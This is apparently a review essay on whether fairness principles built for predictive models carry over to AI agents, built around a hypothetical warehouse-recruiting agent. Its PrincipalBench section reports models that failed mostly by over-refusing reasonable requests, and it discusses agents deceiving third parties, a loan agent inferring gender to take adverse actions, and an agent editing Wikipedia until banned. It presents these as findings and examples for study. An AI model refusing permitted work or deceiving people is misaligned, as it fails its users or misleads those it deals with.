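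They also require fairness while the algorithm is still learning, since the applicants it rejects in that period are real people. This slows learning greatly, because an algorithm that can't yet tell which of two actions is better has to choose them equally often. The proof uses a row of states in which one action moves the algorithm a step forward, the other sends it back to the start, and only the last state may hold a larger reward. With 20 states, an algorithm that chooses at random needs about a million steps on average to reach the end. The time grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas ordinary learning algorithms need only polynomial time. A weaker rule, which only forbids favouring substantially worse actions, removes this exponential dependence on the number of states, but the time still grows exponentially as the algorithm looks further ahead.

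Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that random choice might also breach European non-discrimination law, because it can give two people with similar features different outcomes.

For the warehouse agent, this definition has a more basic weakness, which is that the reward belongs to the firm. Demanding documents from 40 people in group B would count as fair if it paid off for the employer. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, kept the two interests apart. In their lending model, a bank gains or loses money on each loan, and the borrower's credit score rises after repayment or falls after default. The average change in group j's score is

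Δμ_j = Σ_x π_j(x) τ_j(x) Δ(x)

where π_j(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ_j(x) is the chance that the bank lends to them (τ is not a trajectory here), and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, while repayment raises the borrower's score by 1 and default lowers it by 2. The bank breaks even on people with a 0.8 probability of repaying, and borrowers' scores break even at 0.67. Lending to people between these two points loses the bank money but raises their scores on average. If equal lending rates push the bank below 0.67 in the poorer group, the borrowers below that point will be worse off on average. Liu and colleagues proved that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the population. Under a mild assumption, a bank that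 only maximised profit would never cause a decline. Their main model assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, which may understate the harm of refusals.

This result supports the view that a single decision is too small a unit to assess. But the sequence here covers a lending round and its effect on a population, whereas the warehouse agent's trajectory covers only the steps towards filling one job. The firm's trace will usually end before anyone knows how the decision affected the candidates.

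### How researchers have since defined fairness over a sequence

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, gave the decision-maker and the individual separate rewards and redefined demographic parity as equal average cumulative reward for individuals in both groups. This is the rebuilt metric above, with f_i as the sum of person i's rewards, discounted over time. They proved that in some environments no policy satisfies this definition. A policy that does always exists if the individual's reward depends only on the action, as when a loan is worth the same to everyone, because the bank could then ignore applicants' circumstances and allocate loans by lottery.

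An allocation with equal totals can still be unfair in its timing. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two countries that each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. In one plan both countries get 10,000 a month, and in the other the first country gets all its doses before the second gets any, which leaves the second unprotected for longer. Similarly, the recruiting agent could equalise interviews and still offer group A the convenient slots first. The paper therefore defines fairness using a measure of how each party is doing, a rule for combining these measures, and a choice of when to assess them. The assessment could come at the end, every month, after every step or at some event, such as each millionth dose. Because fairness here depends on the history, an agent may also need to remember whom it has already asked for documents.

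Fairness can also be checked too early. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of an employer that has seen three candidates from each group and hired one from group A and two from group B. The hiring rates are one third and two thirds, but six decisions are too few for parity to emerge. The thesis suggests limiting the difference between the rates to a fixed amount only after a set number of decisions. A search with only six interviews would have to be pooled with others to give a useful comparison.

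Later work on delayed effects has been less discouraging than Liu and colleagues' result. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) found that fairness constraints can reduce or widen gaps between groups, depending on what drives changes in people's qualifications. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a fairer lending rule can end up at least as good for both the bank and the applicants, and better for one of them, once each rule is applied to the population it has helped to create. If fairness means doing the best for the worse-off group, this can happen when accepting disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point makes them less costly to the bank in future than rejecting them would. However, a bank that measures its success by accuracy can also appear to gain because applicants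 have become less qualified, so the bank's figures alone don't show that applicants are better off.

### Four stages and the audit of an action log

An auditor of an agent also needs to know where in the trajectory to look. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the path to an action into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Chapter 6 of the book, published as a preprint in October, attaches a different question to each stage:

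| Stage | What to check | In the warehouse search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Accuracy and error rates by group | The estimate that a candidate is qualified |
| Recommendation | The grounds, including any attribute the agent may not use | The proposal to demand a document |
| Decision | Whether the person or software adopting the proposal exercised judgement | A manager's or the agent's approval |
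| Execution | Permission and reversibility | The email to the candidate |

The older metrics apply mainly to predictions. An agent could satisfy them and still treat people unequally when it recommends what to do with a prediction.

Darapaneni and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented loan-servicing agent and a synthetic log of 6,000 accounts. The lender holds no data on gender, but the agent guesses it from names and writes the guess in its reasoning. It takes adverse action, such as proposing to freeze an account, in 36.9% of the cases it labels female and 31.2% of those it labels male. Because the groups might differ in risk, the audit sorts accounts into ten bands by risk score and compares the two groups within each band. The average gap is 6.0 percentage points. A logistic regression that holds risk fixed gives a coefficient of 0.36 for the guess, meaning that a female label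 raises the odds of adverse action by about 43%.

The audit also counts people harmed by wrong guesses about their gender. The agent mislabelled 902 accounts, and 314 of these were subject to an adverse action. An audit that used only true gender would not count a man as a victim of sex bias if the lender froze his account because the agent took him for a woman.

The bias in the book's exercise was planted deliberately, with a coefficient of 0.35, so the exercise shows that the method can recover a known disparity, but not how common such disparities are. The book adds that the audit can't show whether the agent used the guess directly or something correlated with it, that it tests one attribute at a time, and that it depends on a log the agent's designers chose to keep. A recruiter's version would also need an equivalent of the risk score, such as an independent rating of each candidate's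 qualifications, and employers often have nothing that reliable.

### Which function should be equal?

The main difficulty for this view is that a trajectory has very many functions that could be equalised, and equalising one can make another unequal. The document demands in the warehouse example might even be a fairness measure. Suppose each group has 30 qualified people. From the CVs alone, the agent recognises 27 of them in group A but only 18 in group B, perhaps because many people in group B trained abroad. The 3 qualified people it misses in group A are among 10 people with unclear CVs, and the 12 it misses in group B are among 40. The agent interviews everyone it recognises as qualified.

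| Rule for demanding documents | Demands (A, B) | Interviews (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 27, 18 |
| Everyone with an unclear CV | 10, 40 | 30, 30 |
| 10 people with unclear CVs in each group | 10, 10 | 30, 21 on average |
| 40 people in each group | 40, 40 | 30, 30 |

Asking everyone with an unclear CV for documents produces the pattern that looked unfair earlier, but it also finds every qualified person. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) recommends this kind of policy, in which a system collects more information about people who are harder to classify so that error rates even out. Capping demands at 10 per group equalises the burden, but group B loses nine interviews. The last rule equalises both by demanding documents from 30 people in group A whose CVs were already clear, which helps nobody. The same request counts as a burden under one function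 and as a chance to correct an error under another, so an auditor could read the 40 demands as evidence for or against the agent.

Defenders of the view reply that predictive fairness always required this kind of choice. Chouldechova's formula and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that reasonable criteria conflict, and nobody concluded that fairness did not apply to credit scores. Alamdari and colleagues call the definition of fairness a design choice with political implications. Darapaneni and colleagues want organisations to record which criterion they chose and what they gave up by choosing it. The conflicts may sometimes ease over a sequence of decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Somerstep and colleagues that the effects of decisions can remove the incompatibility between common metrics.

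Needing to choose a measure seems to be no objection in principle, but in practice the choice is much less constrained for agents than it was for scoring models. The debate about scoring models centred on a few metrics, all computed from the same three columns of data. An agent's log allows hundreds, and a vendor could search for one that its product passes. An auditor who tests 20 independent measures, each at the usual 5% significance level, will fail a perfectly fair agent on at least one of them 64% of the time. Naming the measures before the run would help with both problems, but there is no settled list to choose from. Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, screened 350 papers, kept 18, and found three overlapping ideas of fairness and fragmented methods of evaluation.

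Any such list would also need to combine burdens with outcomes. In the original warehouse search, the agent never wrote to 280 of the 340 people it found. It made no demands of them and didn't keep them waiting for answers, so on those two measures alone it treated them better than it treated anyone it interviewed.

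## The view that agents need principles the old framework lacks

Some researchers conclude that agents need further principles, because acting for someone creates relationships that producing a score does not. In the warehouse search, an auditor could measure every burden and compare the candidates with one another, but the results would not settle whether the agent may hide the firm's salary ceiling from a candidate, how hard it may press a former boss for a reference, or what it should do when the firm wants something that is bad for the candidates.

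An agent can neglect its principal's interests, and it can mislead or pressure its counterparties. Its work can also affect bystanders, such as a former colleague mentioned in a candidate's reference. The claims of all these people can conflict with one another and with those of the candidates. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a comment in *Nature*, that capable agents raise fresh questions about safety, human–machine relationships and social coordination. They add that people need to know who is responsible for agents "in the wild" and what happens when these agents make mistakes. People who study delegation have made more detailed proposals.

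### The principal-agent problem

Economists have analysed delegation since the 1970s as the principal-agent problem. An agent acts for a principal, the two have different aims, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. Hidden information is something relevant that only the agent knows, as when a job candidate knows their own weaknesses better than the employer does. Hidden action is conduct the principal can't observe, such as how carefully an employee worked. The principal's losses, called agency costs, arise because the agent's work doesn't fully serve the principal's aims and because supervision costs money.

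*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this analysis and the common law of agency to AI agents. The common law of agency is the set of rules that judges in English-speaking countries developed for people who act on behalf of others. The warehouse agent fits the first half of the analysis well. It has read 38 sets of documents that nobody at the firm has read, and the firm can't easily tell whether the agent wrote to 60 people because they were the best ones or because 60 was enough to finish the task.

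The idea of divergent aims applies less straightforwardly to AI agents. A human recruiter might slack off or favour a friend, but Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Their behaviour can still diverge from what the principal wants when the instructions are incomplete. If the firm asks only for a quick hire, the agent may choose whoever replies fastest, even though the firm would have waited a week for a better manager. Kolt also points out that many failures come from a lack of competence, such as when an agent meets a situation unlike anything in its training data.

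Another source of divergence is the company that built the agent, which might, for example, use a customer's confidential information to train new models or write personalised marketing. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a lasting but obscured influence over agents and fit none of agency law's existing categories. Lee proposes reworking the duty of loyalty to account for them.

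### Four duties, and whom they protect

Agency law deals with these problems by giving agents duties. Applied to the warehouse search, the main ones would look like this:

| Duty | Whom it mainly protects | What the agent would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | The firm | Not favour candidates who pay the search tool's vendor |
| Care | The firm | Check that a safety certificate is still valid |
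| Staying within authority | The firm | Not offer a salary the firm hasn't approved |
| Disclosure | The firm and the people the agent deals with | Report problems to the firm, and tell candidates whom it represents |

Under the common law, the duty of loyalty forbids an agent to profit from a deal it makes for the principal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's benefit. Kolt suggests making this duty easier to check in software by presuming that an agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user.

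The limits of an agent's authority are hard to determine because instructions are nearly always ambiguous. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail website, without saying what it may sell or how it may advertise. Under the common law, a human agent is expected to interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Some computer scientists want to train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, so that they ask more often. An agent trained this way and told to "fill this post quickly" might ask before dropping the request for a safety certificate.

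*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes three principles for agents that use other people's websites. Under the delegation principle, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The transparency principle requires platforms to disclose how they treat agents, and agents to identify themselves and whoever they act for. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. Under the principle of proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents only to address concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means.

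The older framework has no equivalent of these rules because a predictive model, unlike the warehouse agent, doesn't visit anyone's website. LinkedIn and other companies restrict automated access in their terms, and a platform may have good reasons to refuse an agent. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist started writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia banned it after volunteer reviewers noticed. Pattison and colleagues accept that ban because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers.

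Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises its user's. By the same reasoning, the user's limits also bind the agent. They count conduct that would be unlawful for the user as a legitimate reason to restrict the agent. The warehouse agent would therefore have no more freedom to discriminate than the firm has. But they mainly want to protect users from platforms, and they don't develop any duties towards the people an agent assesses.

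A general weakness of borrowing from agency law is that its duties of loyalty, care and obedience mostly protect the principal, whereas the older principles mostly protected the decision subject. A firm could impose all these duties on its recruiting agent and make it better at serving the firm against the interests of job applicants.

### What a loyalty test rewards

Research on loyal agents has a similar emphasis. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test in which an agent represents one person while talking to another whose interests may conflict. In the used-car example, the agent represents a seller who asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000 and doesn't want the buyer to know. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to pressure or hints that the seller is in a hurry. It also fails if it becomes so defensive that it refuses reasonable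 requests, such as summarising the seller's own notes for her.

Of the 13 models Li and Shi tested, nine failed in at most 20% of cases and three failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing too much. Li and Shi tried adding seven loyalty rules to the prompt, and training small models to imitate a larger one that had such rules. With both methods, reducing leaks increased refusals or vice versa, and neither method eliminated both. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and dispute charges by phone.) *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to protect their principals, lists two more recent tests of whether an agent serves the person it represents.

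PrincipalBench does protect some outsiders. One category covers the confidentiality of third parties, such as witnesses to an incident, and an agent can also fail by refusing to discuss something its principal has authorised. But the test doesn't score whether the buyer was treated honestly or got a reasonable deal. A recruiting agent that was ideal by this standard would hide the firm's salary ceiling from every candidate, which is normal in a negotiation. If the firm told it to, it might also hide that the depot will close next year, which is much harder to defend. A group fairness metric wouldn't detect this either if the agent hid the closure from everyone.

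Kolt cites a leading English treatise on agency law, according to which agents are expected to be honest with third parties as well as with their principals. A benchmark could reflect this by distinguishing an agent that declines to reveal a fact from one that lies about it.

### A quick hire or a wide search

Loyalty can also conflict with fairness when nobody lies. Suppose the firm tells its agent to fill the post as fast as possible. Of the 340 people the agent found, 240 are in group A and 100 in group B, and people in group B tend to check the network less often. The agent could search in any of these ways:

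| Whom the agent writes to | People contacted (A, B) | Contact rate (A, B) | Days until it has a shortlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 60 people likeliest to reply quickly | 54, 6 | 22.5%, 6% | 2 |
| 5% of each group | 12, 5 | 5%, 5% | 2 |
| 25% of each group | 60, 25 | 25%, 25% | 4 |
| Everyone | 240, 100 | 100%, 100% | 12 |

Demographic parity rules out writing to the 60 quickest repliers, because group B's contact rate is only 0.27 times group A's. It gives no reason to choose among the other three searches. The firm can satisfy the metric without waiting any longer by writing to 5% of each group and ignoring the other 323 people. But this is worse for everybody, including group B, whose contact rate falls from 6% to 5%.

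If the vacancy costs the firm €500 a day, writing to 25% of each group costs it €1,000 more than the fastest search, and writing to everyone costs €5,000 more. How far the agent's loyalty to the firm may go depends on whether the firm should have to bear these costs for the candidates' sake. Comparing groups cannot settle this, even with equalised odds, because the agent could satisfy that criterion while contacting very few people.

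Discrimination law answers part of the question. Under EU law, an employer discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. US law on disparate impact has a similar test of business necessity, but even if the employer passes it, a claimant can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Hiring quickly is probably a legitimate aim. But if groups A and B differ in ethnicity, the firm would struggle to show that it had to write only to the quickest repliers when a balanced search took two more days. Loyalty does not excuse the agent, since agency law requires obedience only to lawful instructions.

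The 5% search is probably lawful, because it puts neither group at a disadvantage. Employers have no general duty to search widely, and a human recruiter who phones three people may be lazy without wronging anyone. A wider search also takes up candidates' time, which weakens the argument that agents should search more widely because software can write to 340 people for almost nothing. If the agent asks all 340 for a CV and a safety certificate, at least 339 of them will be asked to do work that doesn't get them the job.

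A new principle would therefore have to specify how much delay and effort each side should bear. Kolt rejects "single-minded loyalty" and wants agents to promote a more diverse and pluralistic set of interests, but leaves open whose interests they should serve. An agent that serves several parties may also serve none of them well. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who warn that a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty of loyalty) whose loyalties are sharply opposed "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

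It seems more workable to keep the agent loyal to the firm and set fixed limits on what it may do for the firm. The limits could, for example, forbid it to deceive candidates, discriminate against them or demand documents it doesn't need. Lawyers already work roughly this way, since they represent one client but may not lie to the court. The firm would also know in advance which instructions its agent will refuse.

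### People who never chose to use the assistant

How often agents cause trouble for people other than their users is unknown, but there is now a survey of the research. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, screened 3,470 records and kept 58 studies of assistants that developers had organised around one user but that came to involve other people. They extracted 118 cases in which this created an identifiable risk:

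| Kind of risk | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Information crossing from one person's context into another's | 52 |
| Confusion over authority and control of resources | 21 |
| Mistakes about who is speaking or whose turn it is | 20 |
| Poor coordination of a group's wishes or work | 17 |
| Disruption of relationships or social situations | 8 |

The largest category includes assistants that combine a user's emails, messages and calendar entries to infer sensitive facts about the user's friends. The second category includes agents that outsiders pressure into acting against their principal. Researchers had implemented or tested a response for only 32 of the 118 cases. They had only proposed one for another 70, and the review found none for the remaining 16.

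Chen and colleagues caution that the numbers reflect what researchers have studied and don't estimate how common or severe the problems are. The review is more useful on privacy than on fair selection, which is not one of its five categories. Its closest finding to fair selection concerns group planning, where Chen and colleagues found no method shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a feasible and equitable plan.

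Chen and colleagues recommend that policy guidance specify whose information, preference, instruction or resource is involved at each point in a task, since this can change as the task proceeds. When the warehouse agent reads a reference, for instance, the former boss supplied the information, the candidate is its subject and the firm gave the instruction. The former boss may want confidentiality while the candidate wants to correct a mistake. A rule that refers only to "affected persons" does little to resolve this conflict. But data protection law already gives people some rights over information about them, so part of what Chen and colleagues want may be clearer guidance on existing duties.

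### Is agency law enough?

Defenders of existing duties can add that employers have long used recruiters, headhunters and brokers, and that courts have plenty of experience with divided loyalties and unclear instructions. *AI Agents are not ready* lists three properties of AI agents (open-ended tasks, action on the world and control by several parties) and notes that agency doctrine developed to govern exactly these features in people. On this argument, courts could apply the old doctrine to software, so nobody would need to invent new principles.

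But agency law presupposes an agent that someone can sue, dismiss or shame. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't owe anyone a duty. Kolt also argues that the usual ways of controlling agents work badly on software. A bonus doesn't motivate a program that doesn't value money, and a developer who made it value money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Close monitoring takes up the time that a firm hoped to save by using the agent. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways.

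Punishing an agent has similar limits. The firm can switch its agent off, which stops the immediate harm, but the threat of being replaced doesn't make software careful, as it might with a recruiter who needs the salary. The replacement could also run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

The companies behind an agent can be sued or shamed even if the agent cannot. Kolt notes an argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could perhaps train agents to take reputation into account. Corporations, like agents, cannot be imprisoned, but they still have legal duties. Deterrence could therefore still work, as long as developers can turn a duty into reliable behaviour. The evidence that they can is mixed. Li and Shi report that their written rules held the failure rate of one Claude Sonnet model to 19.4% on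 conversations designed to provoke failures. Newer models may do better, but a failure rate that high is a reason to hesitate before relying on an agent.

The objection is mostly right about the content of the duties, since loyalty, care and honesty towards third parties are all old ideas, though they were never part of the fairness and transparency framework for predictive models. But the way to secure them has changed. The threat of legal consequences can help keep a human recruiter to these duties, whereas a vendor has to build the behaviour into an agent and test it before sale. One such test for the warehouse agent would check whether it lies to candidates when a lie would help the firm, which PrincipalBench has no category for.

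## The view that the principles already failed for predictive models

The most sceptical researchers deny that the older principles worked reasonably well even for predictive models, which all the views so far assume. If a bias audit of a CV-scoring model never showed whether an employer treated applicants fairly, there is little point in asking whether the same audit transfers to an agent. Most of these researchers wrote about scoring models or language models, so applying their arguments to agents is usually an inference.

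### A model taken out of its setting

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) give the best-known version of the argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn to describe a system as a black box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore whatever surrounds it. Fairness researchers then treated fairness as a property of the model. But a model is one part of a larger system, such as a court or an employer's hiring process, and fairness and justice are properties of that larger system, so calling the model fair on its own is a category error.

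They describe five "traps" that follow from this error. The framing trap is to leave out people who affect the outcome. The vendor of a pretrial risk tool may guarantee that racial disparities stay below some percentage, but judges follow the tool's recommendations only some of the time. Similarly, a hiring model that recommends 30 of 100 applicants from each of two groups satisfies demographic parity. If a manager then interviews all 30 from group A but only 20 of the 30 from group B, the interview rates are 30% and 20%, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the model hasn't changed.

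The portability trap is reusing a tool where its assumptions don't hold, which can happen even when it moves from one court to another. The formalism trap is reducing fairness to a formula. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and outcome statistics can't distinguish the two. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. A risk score may lead judges to give more weight to preventing crime than to rehabilitation, because it gives them a number only for the first. The solutionism trap is failing to ask whether the technology should exist.

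Selbst and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring, but recommend that auditors include at least one social element, such as the manager, in whatever system they assess. This suggests that the framing trap may be less serious for some agents than it was for scoring models, although the other traps remain. If the warehouse agent sends 32 rejections that no manager reads, its decisions are the outcomes for those 32 people, and an audit of the agent measures what happened to them.

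### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the ideal of transparency, which holds that whoever can see inside a system will know how it works, and that whoever knows how it works can govern it. They question whether anyone can ever open a "black box", and whether opening it would be enough. A related paper, *Transparent to whom?*, concludes that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience.

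Both steps could fail in the warehouse search. The firm could give a rejected candidate the complete trace, including every tool call and email, and the candidate might still not understand why the agent ranked someone else higher. Even a candidate who understood would have no power to change the ranking. This is close to Bovens's distinction between transparency and accountability. However, a tribunal would find it hard to question the firm about a search that left no records.

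### Good predictions and bad decisions

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* and object to many uses of prediction altogether. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then using that prediction to make a decision about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such applications and examined eight closely, including HireVue, a hiring platform that predicts job performance.

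Developers of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. "Against Predictive Optimization" identifies seven flaws that undermine these promises and that better engineering cannot easily fix. It concludes that any such system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer has to show how it avoids the flaws.

Three of the flaws limit accuracy:

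- **The wrong target.** Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their healthcare needs, although unequal access to care makes costs a poor guide to needs.
- **Different populations.** In some US jurisdictions, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool. Its thresholds led to too many detentions there.
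- **Unpredictable futures.** The company Epic claimed that its sepsis tool had an AUC of at least 0.76, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. (AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. Setting higher bail for people whom a model expects to reoffend can make them more likely to reoffend. People may also change their behavior in response to the rule. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own. A system whose statistics are equal across groups can still perpetuate old inequalities. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the time that automation saved. In the Netherlands, 30,000 parents were wrongly accused of welfare fraud because of an algorithm, and they had no recourse.

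Narayanan (2025), who co-wrote the paper, applies similar reasoning to hiring in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but to Narayanan's knowledge none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool that chose at random would satisfy demographic parity on average, but applicants would still have performed for a machine for no reason.

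But Narayanan also lists a few cases in which looking for discrimination helped, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener. He regards fairness metrics as, at best, diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system but can't certify a fair one. If he is right, the question of transfer narrows to whether a metric that can expose a biased scoring model would also expose a biased agent.

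The case against predictive optimisation covers only part of what a recruiting agent does. When the warehouse agent ranks 38 people by how well they would manage a depot, it is predicting their future, and most of the seven flaws could apply. Checking whether a safety certificate is still valid involves no prediction, so an employer that accepted the argument could still use an agent for that and for booking interviews.

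### Six frameworks and a general-purpose model

The objections above apply to models built for one purpose. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that large language models cause further trouble because people use them for almost anything. They examine the main technical definitions of fairness and find that each one either does not logically extend to general-purpose AI or is infeasible in practice. They don't sort the definitions explicitly, but their arguments divide roughly like this:

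| Framework | What it requires | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness through unawareness | The model receives no sensitive attributes | Infeasible |
| Fair representations | The model's internal encoding of a person doesn't reveal the attribute | Infeasible |
| Counterfactual fairness | The output would be the same if the person belonged to another group | Infeasible |
| Group fairness | Rates are equal across groups in some population | Does not extend |
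| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outputs | Does not extend |
| Producer-side fairness | People who supply content get a fair share of attention | Extends only to some uses |

Unawareness made some sense for a table of loan applicants, since a bank could delete the gender column. A language model learns from text that is full of such attributes. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If Portugal is removed, readers can't infer that she speaks the language of Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders couldn't verify a claim of unawareness.

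Fair representations would instead remove an attribute such as gender inside the model. Researchers tried this on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode words' meanings. The embeddings had associated "computer programmer" with men and "homemaker" with women, and later work found that the fix mostly hid this bias. General-purpose models add another difficulty because the same attribute can be irrelevant to one task and essential to another. Gender shouldn't affect a loan decision but may matter in medicine, and current methods can't reliably remove it for one task while preserving it for the rest.

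Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of how a person's life and application would have differed if the person had belonged to another group. Such a model is hard to build for one task, let alone for every task. Replacing a few words in a prompt is much easier, but Anthis and colleagues point out that a realistic counterfactual would change more than what is directly visible in the text.

Group fairness is conceptually hard to apply to a model trained on a large share of the internet and used worldwide. An auditor has to compute rates for some population, such as defendants in one county, and such a model has no obvious population. The auditor also cannot require fairness everywhere, because Lechner and colleagues showed in 2021 that no nontrivial model can be fair across all data distributions. Individual fairness has a similar problem, because it needs a measure of how alike two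 people are, and a measure designed for job applicants would be useless for patients.

Producer-side fairness comes from research on search engines. A model can apply it when a user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco by giving each café a fair share of attention. But if the user asks how people roast coffee beans, the model can take the answer from several websites without sending anyone to them, so the websites get equal attention only because none of them gets any.

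The word "impossibility" in the title of Anthis and colleagues' paper overstates its findings. Chouldechova proved her result algebraically, whereas Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the problems. They also leave open how far real systems can partially satisfy the existing metrics. The paper is more convincing as an argument that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair for all its uses.

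They recommend instead that developers share data on how people use their models and how the models respond. They also want evaluators to test models in particular settings and connect the results to specific harms, rather than rely on "trick tests" such as whether a model assigns the right pronoun to a nurse. Because there are too many settings for people to cover by hand, they suggest using AI to generate and grade tests, with affected people involved in the design, but warn that the AI could reproduce its own blind spots.

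They also hope that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in any context. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated hiring committees, a general reminder to avoid bias backfired, which gives some reason to doubt this.

### From language models to agents

Anthis and colleagues do not discuss agents, but several of their arguments seem to apply more strongly to them. Unawareness becomes harder to achieve because an agent searches for information. The logistics firm could delete names from CVs, but its agent would still read profiles with photographs and a reference that begins "She ran our night shift".

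An agent may also need an attribute for one step and have to ignore it in the next. If a candidate asks to move an interview because she is about to give birth, the agent needs this information to find a new date, but the pregnancy must not affect her ranking. The same model handles both steps, often with the same email in its context. The scaffold could hide the email when the agent ranks candidates, but its designers would have to foresee the problem.

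### Criteria that need real people

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a case where the standard fairness criteria cannot be applied. The researchers asked each of six language models 30 times to create a character who is a CEO in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population. The data do not determine which of these figures, if either, the models should match.

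They checked 13 standard fairness criteria and found that none supplies a target for the characters a model invents. Demographic parity and the other group criteria require existing people who already belong to groups, and a decision about each person. Equalised odds and predictive parity also require a true outcome, which an invented executive doesn't have. Individual fairness requires real people to compare, and the causal criteria require a causal model of them. A prompt that mentions no group trivially satisfies unawareness, but that doesn't constrain which characters the model produces.

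Most of this does not apply to the warehouse agent's candidates, because they are real people. It would apply if the agent first wrote a profile of an imaginary ideal manager and then searched for similar people. The question of what to compare results with also arises in other settings, and Zheng and colleagues mention diversity targets in search as one example.

Suppose group B makes up 29% of the 340 people the agent found, 40% of local residents and 20% of current warehouse managers. The agent should send about 18, 24 or 12 of its 60 messages to people in group B, depending on which of these populations we use for comparison. Demographic parity gives 18 only if we treat the agent's search results as the right population.

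### Is approximate fairness enough?

One reply to the pessimists is that they ask for too much precision. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that the conflict between group metrics arises when exact equality is required, whereas practitioners often accept a gap of 2, 5 or 10 percentage points. They showed, analytically and in experiments on five real datasets, that many models satisfy three supposedly incompatible constraints if a small margin of error is allowed.

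One of their equations relates accuracy to the error rates:

ACC = (1 − FNR) × p + (1 − FPR) × (1 − p)

Again, p is the share of the group that is qualified. Before training a model, someone who knows p for both groups and chooses a tolerance for each metric can work out which combinations of error rates are possible.

The same idea works for predictive parity. In the earlier hiring example, 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B were qualified. This model keeps every gap below 10 points:

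| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 7 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 5% |
| Qualified share of the selected | 85% | 80% |

This is real progress on a problem that looked hopeless, but the tolerance still allows large differences between the groups. An unqualified person in group A is nearly three times as likely to be selected as one in group B. Demographic parity still fails badly, with 47 people selected from one group and 20 from the other. The model is also more accurate than the original, which selected 10 unqualified people from group A and 16 from group B. But Bell and colleagues found that having fewer places to fill can make more models feasible, which would help in a search that ends with six interviews.

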